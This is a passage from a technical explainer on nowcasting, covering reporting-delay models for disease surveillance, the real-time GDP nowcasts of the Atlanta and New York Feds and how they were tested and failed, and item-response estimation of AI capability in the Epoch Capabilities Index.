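A computer then simulates many plausible combinations of the λs, the delay probabilities and the missing cells. In each simulation, Friday's total is the 30 reports already received plus a simulated number of late ones. The middle 95% of these totals is the prediction interval. It cannot go below 30, because the model assumes that nobody withdraws a report.

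### What successive models added

Höhle and an der Heiden developed their model after a 2011 outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli* in Germany caused 855 cases of haemolytic-uraemic syndrome, a severe complication. Hospitals reported these cases to local health departments, which sent the reports through state departments to the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. The basic version of the model corrects for right truncation and accounts for uncertainty about both the delays and the counts. It treats each day's cases as unrelated to the previous day's.

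An extended version adds a smooth epidemic curve and lets delays change on a known date. On 23 May 2011 the authorities asked local and state departments to report suspected cases directly, without the usual quality checks, so delays before that date did not predict later delays well.

In *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (2020), McGough, Johansson and colleagues introduced the random walk in a software package, NobBS. They compared it with Höhle and an der Heiden's basic model on 989 weeks of dengue cases in Puerto Rico and 170 weeks of flu-like illness in the United States. Only about 4% of dengue cases reached the database in the week the patient fell ill, because they needed laboratory confirmation. The older model produced nowcasts in 55% of weeks, because it needed at least one initial report. In those weeks its relative error was 1.24, against 0.46 for NobBS.

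The flu results were closer because 82% of cases were reported the same week, leaving less to estimate. The older model had a slightly smaller error, but none of its 95% intervals contained the final count. All of the NobBS intervals did, which suggests they were too wide. Smoothing may not explain the whole difference, since NobBS also used a negative binomial distribution for the flu data.

NobBS assumes that delay probabilities are constant within its moving window. *Nowcasting the COVID-19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) keeps the random walk but lets the probabilities drift, and the direction of the drift changes every two weeks. It also adjusts for the day of the week, because offices process fewer reports at weekends. Both changes were useful in Bavaria, where the average delay between a person falling ill and the local health authority receiving a report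 rose from about 6 days to 9 within a month.

The Bavarian data were also incomplete, because only 45% of case records gave a usable date for the start of symptoms. Günther and colleagues estimated the missing dates from the patient's age, the week and the weekday. Their nowcast, which used data up to 8 April 2020, showed that the number of people falling ill each day had levelled off around 20 March and then started to fall. Daily reported cases were still rising rapidly at that point, because they included people who had fallen ill a week or more earlier.

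Günther and colleagues tested the effect of changing delays on artificial data whose true totals they knew. A model that ignored changes in the delays produced 95% intervals that contained the true total only 53% of the time. A model that allowed the delays to change over time raised this to 95%. The artificial data came from a delay model similar to the one being tested, so this result probably overstates how well the model performs. On real Bavarian data, the version with weekday effects reached 82%.

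Many teams estimate missing dates, late reports and the speed of transmission in separate steps. Lison and colleagues found that this can bias the results when delays are long, because a smoothing assumption made in one step affects all the later ones. Under a simple random walk, for example, cases are as likely to fall as to rise tomorrow, a poor assumption during exponential growth. Lison and colleagues combined the steps in a single model, so that evidence about transmission also informs the estimate of unreported cases. The model's components are now part of epinowcast, a software package that lets users choose how to model growth, delays and missing dates.

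### How accurate the nowcasts have been

New York City's health department used NobBS during the first COVID-19 wave and later checked the results against the completed counts. In *Evaluation of Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking*, Greene, McGough and colleagues (2020) reran the nowcasts for people diagnosed between 22 March and 31 May 2020. Half of all reports arrived within two days, and each nowcast covered the previous seven days. The table compares the settings the department used at the time with the best settings it found later.

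| Settings | Average error, cases per day | Share of 95% intervals containing the final count |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week window, Poisson | 544 | 16% |
| Two-week window, negative binomial | 306 | 81% |

For comparison, the average weekday had 2,914 cases. The original settings gave tolerable estimates, but their intervals were far too narrow. The improvement is partly hindsight, because Greene and colleagues chose the better settings using the same ten weeks they report results for. Even with the better settings, the intervals missed about one day in five. NobBS did not adjust for the day of the week, so the department stopped publishing nowcasts for weekend tests.

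Mellor and colleagues ran a more cautious test on norovirus in England in the winter of 2023/24. They chose each model's settings using data from four weeks in October and kept them while re-estimating the models weekly until 10 March. About 20% of each week's cases entered the database after the week had ended. The baseline in the table repeats the count from the same day of the previous week. The time-series model forecasts the latest week from earlier weeks and does not use its partial counts. The additive model fits smooth curves to cases and delays.

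| Model | Average error, cases per day | 90% interval coverage, daily | 90% interval coverage, weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.7 | no real interval | no real interval |
| Time-series model | 7.2 | 90% | 83% |
| epinowcast | 4.1 | 88% | 96% |
| Additive model | 3.4 | 89% | 78% |

Using the partial counts cut the average error by around half. The additive model was slightly more accurate than epinowcast and took 10 seconds to run instead of 10 minutes. Its intervals were well calibrated for single days but too narrow for weekly totals, probably because its errors within a week tended to go in the same direction. When Mellor and colleagues added symptom data from the health service's online advice site to the time-series model, its error more than doubled.

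Eight teams in Germany nowcast COVID-19 hospitalisations every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, under rules that Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues had registered in advance (*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, 2023). Each day, the teams estimated the figures for that day and each of the previous 28 days as they would stand on 8 August 2022.

The German indicator counts patients by the date a health authority registered their positive test, even if they went into hospital weeks later. Its delays therefore include the time from registration to admission as well as the time needed to report the admission. On the same day, 50–60% of the final figure was available, rising to about 85% after two weeks. After 70 days, more than 3% was still missing.

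This affected policy because Germany based its restrictions on the uncorrected figure, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 hospitalisations per 100,000 people. More than 75% of the final figure was available on the same day in Bremen, but less than 50% in Saxony. An initial figure of 3 would typically have led to a final figure below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony.

Wolffram and colleagues scored the nowcasts with a measure that penalises both wide intervals and final figures that fall outside them. Most models scored about 80% better than the uncorrected data, and the best model, from Ilmenau University of Technology, scored about 90% better. For the latest week, the average of all the teams' nowcasts did best.

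Nearly all the intervals were too narrow, especially for dates two to four weeks before the estimate was made. Most teams had assumed a maximum delay of around 40 days, so their models left out reports that took longer to arrive. This hardly mattered for same-day estimates because their intervals were wide. The intervals for older dates were so narrow that a small downward bias was enough to put the final figure outside them.

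Ilmenau's model allowed for delays of up to 84 days and also used the number of confirmed infections. When the researchers reran it with a 42-day limit, it did only slightly worse, so the longer limit cannot explain most of its advantage. The teams behind the two best-calibrated models, Ilmenau and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, calculated their intervals from the errors of their own past nowcasts. The Karlsruhe model was otherwise a simple multiplication method, similar to the chain ladder. Its central estimates were worse than average, but its realistic intervals gave it the best overall score for the 16 German states.

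### When delays change suddenly

The count for the latest day depends on how many events happened and what share of them has been reported, both of which are unknown. Thirty reports could mean 60 events with 50% reported or 100 events with 30% reported. The model estimates the reported share from past delays. If that share is usually 50% but reporting suddenly slows and it falls to 30%, the model will estimate 60 events when there were 100. If reporting speeds up, the model will show a surge that has not happened.

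In mid-November 2021, COVID-19 patients overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony and reports slowed abruptly. Most of the German models then gave estimates that were too low. Wolffram and colleagues knew about the disruption and put a warning on their website. The same error occurred after the Easter weekend of 2022, when fewer early reports than usual came in.

In England, unusually few early norovirus reports arrived in the week ending 14 January 2024. Epinowcast and the additive model underestimated cases, but the time-series model was unaffected because it did not use the partial counts. Averaging the three models reduced the error that week.

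Shortening the moving window helps a model adapt to new delays, but it leaves less data for estimating everything else. On the dengue data, McGough and colleagues found that a five-week window gave a relative error of 7.4, while windows of 12 weeks or longer gave about 0.6. Höhle and an der Heiden's extended model can handle a sudden change in delays only if the user knows when it happened.

Counts can also fall when officials delete mistaken entries, as happened in Bremen in January 2022. Nowcasts made just before the deletion were too high. Adding a second indicator can also cause errors if its link to the target changes. Ilmenau's model assumed that a constant share of infected people would need hospital treatment. When the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta in January 2022, that share fell and the model overestimated hospitalisations. Google Flu Trends had failed for a similar reason.

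### Small counts and events that nobody reports

Small early counts make estimates unreliable because each report represents many cases that have not yet been reported. When 4% of dengue cases appear in the first week, one report represents 25 cases. In the week of 3 August 1998, first-week reports in Puerto Rico rose by 16, after ten weeks of changing by fewer than three a week on average. Simple scaling would turn those 16 reports into 400 extra cases, when the average week had 48 cases in total. Despite its smoothing, NobBS greatly overestimated that week's cases, and it corrected itself a week later. The same thing happened in August 2010.

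Reporting delays provide no information about events that never enter the data, so these methods estimate how many cases will eventually be reported, not how many occur. If the reported share is constant, the nowcast will understate the number of cases but still show the right trend. Suppose 100 people fall ill each day and doctors detect 20% of them. A perfect nowcast would be 20 cases a day. If wider testing raised detection to 40%, the nowcast would double to 40, even though the same number of people were falling ill.

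Greene and colleagues note that the rapid expansion of testing in New York in spring 2020 strongly influenced the shape of the epidemic curve. Changes in detection can similarly distort any count that depends on someone noticing and reporting an event, including counts of AI incidents. Günther and colleagues recommend comparing case nowcasts with hospital admissions and deaths, which depend less on how many people get tested.

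## Testing a nowcast on the data available at the time

A nowcasting model can look accurate on past data because the test used figures that nobody had at the time. Today's data sets contain revised growth rates, completed case counts and the outcomes the model was meant to estimate. A fair test gives the model only the data available on each past date.

### The procedure

A full test has six steps:

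1. State the target, such as BEA's first estimate of GDP growth, before looking at any results.
2. Choose the dates for each nowcast, such as every Friday until the day before the official figure comes out.
3. For each date, load the vintage from that day and estimate the model's coefficients on it alone.
4. Store the nowcast and its interval, and don't change them later.
5. Compare each nowcast with the target. Average the errors separately for each stage of the quarter, and count how often the intervals contain the target.
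6. Score a simple rule and professional forecasts from the same dates in the same way.

In *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) followed most of these steps to test the New York Fed's dynamic factor model on quarters from spring 2006 onwards. They started each nowcast a month before the quarter began, added new data every Friday and re-estimated the coefficients once a quarter. They scored the nowcasts made eight weeks, four weeks and one day before BEA's first estimate.

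Two measures of error are common. The average absolute error ignores whether each estimate was too high or too low. The root-mean-squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. Errors of 0, 0, 0 and 4 points have an average absolute error of 1 but an RMSE of 2.

The meaning of a good score depends on which models the nowcast is compared with. *Deep Dynamic Factor Models* (Andreini, Izzo and Ricco, 2020) compares a neural-network version of the factor model with a standard factor model and a rule that predicts growth from its own previous value, using real-time US data. It reports errors up to about 15% smaller. The comparison needed the standard factor model because beating only the simple rule would not have shown that the neural network added anything.

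### Archives of old vintages

The third step needs an archive that records when each figure came out. Diebold (2022), in *Real-Time Real Economic Activity*, names the Philadelphia Fed's Real-Time Dataset for Macroeconomists and the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED as the two main sources for the United States. Each series is a table with a row for each reference period and a column for each vintage. A nowcaster recreating a nowcast as of 1 April 2026 uses only that day's column. Anyone testing an AI nowcast would need a similar record of test scores.

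Without an archive of past data releases, researchers often take today's revised data and delete the newest figures to imitate publication delays. This reproduces the ragged edge but leaves out the errors in first releases, so the model looks more accurate than it would have been at the time.

Suppose GDP growth changes by 0.5 points for each one-point change in production growth, and all other influences add an error variance of 0.5. A model with this coefficient has an RMSE of √0.5, or 0.71 points, when tested on revised production data. In use, it has to rely on first releases. If these contain noise with a variance of 1, they add 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to the error variance, which raises the RMSE to √0.75, or 0.87 points, about 22% higher than in the test.

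### Hindsight in the model

Testing on old vintages excludes later data, but the researcher still chooses the model with today's knowledge. Diebold ranks four kinds of test by how much hindsight they allow.

| Coefficients estimated on | Data used | Hindsight that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sample | Latest revised figures | Later quarters, revisions, design of the model |
| Data up to each date | Latest revised figures | Revisions, design of the model |
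| Data up to each date | Old vintages | Design of the model |
| Whatever the nowcaster used that day | Whatever the nowcaster used that day | None |

The test in the last row requires nowcasts that somebody published or stored at the time. Diebold argues that only these are fully credible, because statistical methods improve, nowcasters replace indicators, and software has bugs that a later reconstruction would not repeat. He notes that long records of such nowcasts are rare. Economists often use "pseudo real-time" for a test that imitates the delays but uses revised data, while Diebold uses it for the test on old vintages in the third row.

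The New York Fed's test belongs in the third row. Almuzara and colleagues call its results "historical reconstructions" because they developed the model's techniques later. From 1 April 2020 their model includes a special COVID factor that switches off after September, though nobody could have known on that date when to switch it off.

Language models can also leak later data into the test through their training text. Suppose a researcher in late 2026 gives a language model the data available in October 2025 and asks for a nowcast of third-quarter growth. The model's training text may include news reports of the official figure, so a good answer could come from memory. Restricting the prompt to an old vintage does not remove what the model learned in training, and the model may not ignore later events even if told to.

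One check is to ask the language model for past growth rates without supplying any indicators. Accurate answers would suggest that it is recalling the published figures. A safer test uses only quarters whose official figures appeared after the model's training text was collected, but there are few of these, and the count restarts with each new model. For a model with training text up to December 2025, BEA had published only four new first estimates by November 2026.

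### The records of GDPNow and the New York Fed model

GDPNow has a long record of stored nowcasts. The Atlanta Fed makes no judgemental adjustments and does not change the code during a quarter, so nobody can alter the model in response to an unwelcome result. According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page, final nowcasts from the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025 had an average absolute error of 0.77 percentage points and an RMSE of 1.17. The first 11 of those 56 quarters predate the model's public launch.

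The page also gives an RMSE of 1.15 for a test on revised data from 2000 to 2013. The two figures are close, but this does not show that using revised data has little effect on the test result, because the figures cover different periods and the bank has improved the model over time.

The overall average also hides a decline in accuracy. The Atlanta Fed's *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025) reports that the average error of final nowcasts was 0.51 percentage points from 2014 to 2019 and 0.65 from 2021 to early 2025. Nowcasts made 80 days before the release in the earlier period were about as accurate as those made 20 days before it in the later period.

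The bank published two nowcasts for the first quarter of 2025. The standard version missed by 2.4 points, and a version adjusted for gold imports missed by 1.2. The bank used the adjusted version to calculate the 0.65 figure. Using the standard one would raise the average over those 17 quarters to about 0.72 points.

GDPNow has been about as accurate as professional forecasters. The Atlanta Fed's *Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during Pandemic* (2022) reports average errors of about 0.5 percentage points before the pandemic for both GDPNow and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. From the start of the pandemic until early 2022, the average errors were 1.9 points for GDPNow and 1.7 for the survey. Since 2021, GDPNow has been slightly more accurate than the Blue Chip survey of forecasters on total growth but slightly less accurate on the components. The Atlanta Fed attributes the better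 accuracy on total growth to luck, because GDPNow's component errors happened to cancel more often.

The table gives the RMSE of the New York Fed's reconstructed nowcasts, calculated from the squared errors that Almuzara and colleagues report. The later period starts in the last quarter of 2020, so it leaves out the most extreme pandemic quarters.

| Time before BEA's first estimate | 2006 to 2019 | Late 2020 to early 2023 |
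|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Four weeks | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| One day | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |

Before the pandemic, the nowcasts improved as data came in, but in the later period the last month of data made them slightly worse. That period has only ten quarters, and one of them, the first quarter of 2022, accounts for almost 40% of the total squared error. The final nowcast for that quarter was 4.1%, while BEA's first estimate was −1.4%. GDPNow's final nowcast was 0.4%.

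Before the pandemic, the redesigned model was only slightly more accurate than its predecessor, with a final RMSE of 1.1 points against 1.2. GDPNow's average error of 0.51 points from 2014 to 2019 looks better than either, but the New York Fed's test also covers the 2008 recession.

### The pandemic

The ADS index, named after Aruoba, Diebold and Scotti, estimates American business conditions for each day. The Philadelphia Fed has published it since December 2008 and kept every vintage, which let Diebold study what users saw during the pandemic. The index comes from a small dynamic factor model with six indicators: weekly claims for unemployment benefit, four monthly series including payroll employment, and quarterly GDP. A value of zero means average growth, and before 2020 the index had never fallen below −5.

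| Date in 2020 | New data | Index for the latest day |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Weekly benefit claims | −0.2 |
| 26 March | Weekly benefit claims | −14.5 |
| 2 April | Weekly benefit claims | −31.0 |
| 7 May | Weekly benefit claims | −0.6 |
| 8 May | April payroll employment | −36.2 |
| 4 June | Weekly benefit claims | −16.8 |
| 5 June | May payroll employment | +2.6 |

On 19 March, claims rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. The Kalman filter treated nearly all of the rise as measurement error, which would have been sensible in normal times because an odd reading in a single series is usually an error. When claims jumped far more a week later, the filter attributed the rise to the economy. The index then recovered through April because claims were falling, though still very high. It dropped to a record low in one day when April's payroll figure was added.

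By late June the data showed a single trough in early April, with growth back above average in the first half of May. The index had therefore fallen to its lowest reading at about the time the recovery began, and it did not clearly show the return to growth until 5 June. Diebold, who helped design the index, stresses that its estimates converged quickly. They did compared with the official dating committee, which announced the recession's end in July 2021, but a policymaker relying on the index in May would have been badly misled.

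It had done better after the 2008 financial crisis. Its first vintage, in December 2008, was too optimistic because it came between two sharp falls in output. But by the end of 2009 it correctly showed that the recession had ended in June or July, before the official announcement in September 2010.

The New York Fed had published its Staff Nowcast since April 2016 and suspended it in September 2021, blaming volatile data. According to investingLive's *New York Fed suspends GDP Nowcast model* (2021), the previous week's nowcast had been 3.8%. The New York Fed resumed publication in September 2023 with several changes:

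- The size of typical shocks can now vary over time.
- The model can classify an extreme movement as a one-off outlier.
- A trend allows for slow changes in long-run growth.
- A temporary factor covers the pandemic months.
- Each nowcast comes with 50% and 68% intervals.

These changes did not solve the problem of extreme data. In the reconstruction, the redesigned model's nowcast for the second quarter of 2020 fell to −143.1% in early May, after the April employment figures were released. This is impossible because an economy cannot shrink by more than 100%. The final nowcast was about −36.5%, compared with BEA's first estimate of −32.9%.

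### Gold imports in early 2025

The blogger Mish reported in *How Did Gold Imports Exacerbate the Huge Decline in GDPNow Nowcast* that GDPNow's nowcast for the first quarter fell from 2.3% to −1.5% on 28 February 2025. Importers had rushed to bring gold bars into the United States. In *The Switch*, Higgins (2025), who created GDPNow, puts gold imports at an average of $29.1 billion a month in January and February. Imports of gold bars alone had been about $2 billion in November.

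GDPNow took its import data from the trade statistics, which include gold bars, but BEA adjusts for gold when it calculates GDP. The model therefore subtracted gold purchases that would not reduce official growth in the same way. Higgins calculates that gold imports continuing at that pace in March would have lowered the nowcast by 3.6 points if the model had given the trade data full weight. The actual distortion was a little over half that, because the model forecast smaller gold imports for March and gave the monthly trade data only partial weight.

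The surge was hard to spot because the main trade report listed most gold bars under "finished metal shapes". Its line for gold had never exceeded $9 billion a month. A separate BEA table, published 90 minutes later, reclassified the bars as gold.

The Atlanta Fed kept the standard model running and published a gold-adjusted version alongside it from 6 March. This followed its rule against changing the code during a quarter. The adjusted version became the standard one on 30 April. The bank also stopped using one category of the advance trade report, because that report does not separate gold bars from other industrial supplies.

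BEA's first estimate for the quarter was −0.3%, compared with final nowcasts of −2.7% from the standard model and −1.5% from the adjusted one. Gold therefore explains only half of the standard model's 2.4-point miss. Inventories added 0.3 points to growth in both nowcasts, but 2.25 points in BEA's estimate. BEA had raised its March inventory estimate to account for the surge in other imports, and the monthly data used by the model did not include that adjustment.

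People who discounted the negative nowcast also made large errors. In early March, GDPNow stood at −2.4%, while Goldman Sachs, which had already allowed for gold, estimated 1.3% and Bank of America estimated 1.9%, according to Calculated Risk's *Q1 GDP Tracking* (2025). Compared with BEA's first estimate, Goldman was 1.6 points too high, Bank of America was 2.2 points too high, and GDPNow was 2.1 points too low.

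### The government shutdown of late 2025

The US government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 delayed some statistics and prevented agencies from collecting the data for others. BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* lists both. September's employment report came out 48 days late. The household survey that measures unemployment did not take place in October, and BLS could not collect the data afterwards.

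GDPNow's estimate of third-quarter growth barely moved during the shutdown, going from 3.8% in early October to 4.0% in early November, while Bank of America's stayed at 2.8% (Calculated Risk, *Q3 GDP Tracking*, 2025). GDPNow's 7 October update, quoted in MishTalk's *GDP for 2025 Q3 May Be Delayed. What Are the Current Estimates?* (2025), used only one new release, a private survey of service firms. The Atlanta Fed skipped updates when no new monthly data had arrived. With so little new data, the stability of the estimate was not evidence that it was accurate, although it was fairly close to the 4.4% growth that BEA later reported.

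According to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the agency estimated October's consumer prices by carrying forward September's prices for goods and services and April's rents, which came from the same group of homes due to be surveyed in October. It did not want to introduce an untested method at short notice.

If rents were rising by 0.3% a month, this method would record no rise in October and the usual 0.3% in November. The rent index would then stay about 0.3% too low until BLS returned to the same homes in April 2026 and recorded a monthly rise of about 0.6%. Most other prices caught up in November. A nowcaster who knew the method could anticipate the April jump, but a model without that information would not predict it.

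The Cleveland Fed filled the gap in its inflation model with the model's own October 2025 estimates. It then calculated November's inflation from the estimated October price level and the official November one, as its *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) explains. If the October inflation estimate was 0.1 percentage points too high, November's was about 0.1 points too low. The bank warned that both figures depended on the model, so neither is an independent test of it.

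Substitutes for the unemployment rate were poor. O'Trakoun (2025), in *Phantom Figures*, looked at the share of insured workers claiming benefits, which had stayed at 1.3% even though the official unemployment rate had risen in the latest data. This share can miss new entrants to the labour market, who often don't qualify for benefits, and people who have been unemployed for a long time, who may have used theirs up.

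GDPNow's largest error of the episode came later, in its nowcast for the fourth quarter. The final nowcast was 3.0%, according to investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDP Now growth estimate for the 1st quarter 3.1%* (2026), but BEA's first estimate was 1.4%. That was below every forecast in the survey cited in Bloomberg's *US GDP Grows 1.4%, Missing Forecasts on Shutdown, Trade* (2026). Xinhua's *US Q4 GDP grows 1.4%, well below estimate* (2026) reported the Commerce Department's estimate that the shutdown had cut growth by about one percentage point. Even if GDPNow missed that effect entirely, about 0.6 points of its 1.6-point error would remain unexplained.

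### Warning signs

Errors that keep the same sign suggest that the model is missing something persistent, but they can also occur by chance. In the New York Fed's reconstruction, the final nowcast was below BEA's first estimate for five quarters in a row, from the second quarter of 2020 to the second quarter of 2021. Almuzara and colleagues list 13 quarters. If errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, a series of that length has about a 30% chance of containing a run of at least five with the same sign.

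Such a run is a reason to look for a cause, but correcting for it automatically could make the next nowcast worse. The average shortfall over those five quarters was 3.4 points, and adding it to the next nowcast would have increased the error from 1.3 points to 4.7. Surprises in monthly and weekly releases accumulate faster than quarterly errors, so nowcasters can use them to detect a persistent problem sooner.

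A nowcast that depends heavily on one series also needs checking. Net exports accounted for 3.3 points of GDPNow's 3.8-point fall on 28 February 2025, going by the figures in Calculated Risk's *A Comment on GDPNow* (2025). In the New York Fed's model, labour data caused 14% of the nowcast's movement in 2017–2019 but 42% over 2014–2022, a period that includes the pandemic.

Nowcasters can rerun the model without a suspect series or compare the result with closely related data. Higgins compared GDPNow's implied growth in goods output with growth in manufacturing production, since the two usually move together. The standard nowcast was far outside the range suggested by their past relationship, while the gold-adjusted nowcast was close to the lower edge of that range. This check was possible before BEA published its GDP estimate.

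If outcomes fall outside a model's intervals too often, the model understates its uncertainty. In the second quarter of 2020, the New York Fed's reconstructed nowcast fell from about −16% to −143% in one update, yet its 68% interval was only about 6.5 points wide after the April re-estimation. By the end of the quarter the interval had narrowed to 2.8 points, and BEA's first estimate fell well outside it. The next quarter's final interval was 2.7 points wide, but the nowcast was 8.2 points too low.

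In less extreme conditions, poor coverage takes years to detect. Over 20 quarters of independent results, a correct 68% interval would contain the target between 10 and 17 times in about 95% of samples. If the interval's true coverage were only 50%, the count would still fall within that range in 59% of samples.

When forecasters disagree more than usual, a nowcaster can widen an interval before the official figure shows that it was too narrow. In May 2025, the gap between the highest and lowest Blue Chip forecasts was much wider than in March. From past surveys, the Atlanta Fed estimated that, 80 days before the release, a gap that wide went with errors 0.92 points larger than the average disagreement of 2014–2019 would imply.

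## Estimating AI capability from an incomplete table of test results

AI benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. Their results form a table with a row for each system and a column for each benchmark, and most of the cells are empty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the table.

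The gaps follow a pattern, because evaluators have little reason to run old systems on benchmarks that are far too hard for them, or new systems on benchmarks that have become too easy. A simple average of each system's scores would therefore penalise the newest systems for taking the hardest tests. Ho and colleagues avoid this by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark together with the capability of every system. Epoch AI uses the same approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks.

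### How the ECI works

The ECI uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Its main equation gives the score a system should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A larger α makes the expected score rise faster as capability increases. The expected score follows an S-shaped logistic curve as capability increases, steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

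The equation makes it possible to compare two systems that have no benchmark in common, as long as other systems' scores link the benchmarks they took. Suppose system A scores 60% on benchmark 1 and system B scores 60% on benchmark 2. System C takes both, scoring 80% on benchmark 1 and 30% on benchmark 2. Benchmark 2 must be harder, so B is more capable than A. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, B's capability is about 22 points higher than A's.

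Actual scores vary around the expected ones. The ECI describes this variation with a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level, then

standard deviation = 2σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

When σ is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points for an expected score of 50%, 6 points for 90% and 2 points for 99%. A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes scores of 0 and 1 to 0.001 and 0.999.

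The data determine only the relative sizes of the gaps between systems. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two systems have no margin of error, and the interval for any other system describes its position relative to them.

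Ho and colleagues fitted their version by least squares. Epoch now uses a Bayesian method that assumes almost nothing in advance about capability and difficulty, but assumes that slopes and noise levels are broadly similar across benchmarks. This stops a benchmark with few scores from getting an extreme slope or noise level. Epoch publishes the average of the plausible values for C as the ECI score, with a 90% interval.

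Epoch publishes a score only for systems with at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%. Once a system qualifies, its results outside that range count too. The rule could delay estimates for the most capable new systems, because they score above 90% on many older benchmarks.

### Comparison with a dynamic factor model

The ECI is closely related to the factor models that economists use to nowcast GDP.

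| | Factor model for GDP | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Row of the data | Month | AI system |
| Column of the data | Economic series | Benchmark |
| Latent state | Factor fₜ | Capability C |
| Strength of the link | Loading λᵢ | Slope α |
| Typical level of the column | Average, set to zero by rescaling | Difficulty D |
| Shape of the link | Straight line | Logistic curve |
| Unexplained part | eᵢₜ | Beta noise |
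| Change over time | fₜ = afₜ₋₁ + uₜ | No equation |

Factor analysis and item response theory are similar enough that *AI Cartography* (2026) fits its factor model to benchmark answers twice, once with a method from each. Both kinds of model leave blank cells out of the calculation.

The main difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that a GDP model's transition equation gives it a starting estimate for each new month, while the ECI has no such equation. Epoch AI uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about how capability depends on a system's release date, its developer or the computing power used to train it. A new system with no scores therefore has no estimate, even if its developer's last five releases each improved on the one before.

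The ECI model does not build in higher scores for newer systems, so the steady rise in ECI scores comes from the test results. Epoch AI then fits a trend to the scores separately, and finds that the frontier (the most capable system at each date) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The ECI estimates the capability of systems that evaluators have already tested, while a nowcaster wants to know the capability of the best system today. To estimate the second from the first, the nowcaster has to add an assumption about time.

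### How much one score tells us

Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning work on unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. A system with an ECI of 150 has an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

The curve's slope at any point is α × μ × (1 − μ). At an ECI of 150, one extra point of capability adds 4.2 percentage points to the ARC-AGI score but only 1.9 to the WeirdML score. A 5-percentage-point error in a score therefore shifts the capability estimated from that score alone by about 1.2 ECI points for ARC-AGI and 2.6 for WeirdML.

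ARC-AGI loses this advantage for more capable systems. The table shows the approximate standard error of an ECI estimate based on one score, assuming noise of 10 percentage points for both benchmarks.

| True capability | ARC-AGI: expected score | ARC-AGI: standard error | WeirdML: expected score | WeirdML: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 72% | 2.1 points | 59% | 5.1 points |
| 160 | 96% | 4.6 points | 76% | 5.9 points |
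| 170 | 99% | 12.7 points | 88% | 7.6 points |

At 150, the ARC-AGI score is much more informative than the WeirdML score. By 170 it provides very little information, and WeirdML is the better guide despite its shallow slope. As in a Kalman update, each score should be weighted in inverse proportion to its squared standard error, so the ARC-AGI score should get less than 3% of the weight at 170 that it gets at 150.

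A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 91% and the original GPT-4 scored 92%, according to an older table from Epoch AI. Their ECI scores in the same table were 119.8 and 125.7, almost six points apart. A nowcaster who had only the GSM8K results would have thought them about equally capable.

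Faulty questions make saturation worse. In the ECI equation, a sufficiently capable system scores 100%, but Ho and colleagues note that benchmark errors can keep actual scores lower. If 5% of ARC-AGI's reference answers were wrong, a perfect system would score 95%. That score alone would imply an ECI of about 159, however capable the system was.

Newer and harder tests lose precision in the same way. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyses answers from 29 systems to 428 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The questions separate moderately capable systems well but measure the strongest ones much less precisely.

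One remedy is to use only the questions that are still difficult. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) removes every question that the three most capable systems all answer correctly, then estimates capability from the rest. It keeps each question's original difficulty estimate, so the results stay on the same scale. The selection probably makes those three systems look slightly worse than they are, because each remaining question is one that at least one of them failed. The method also needs answers to individual questions, whereas the ECI uses only overall scores.

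Epoch's intervals are wider for recent systems, as these examples from Epoch AI's September 2026 data show.

| System | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

Saturation is one likely reason why some systems have wider intervals than others. Another is the choice of fixed points. The scale sets GPT-5 at exactly 150, so systems close to it have narrow intervals and systems further away have wider ones. The intervals for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap almost entirely, but it may still be possible to rank them. An error in the slope of a hard benchmark would move both estimates in the same direction, so the gap between them may be more certain than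 either score.

### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

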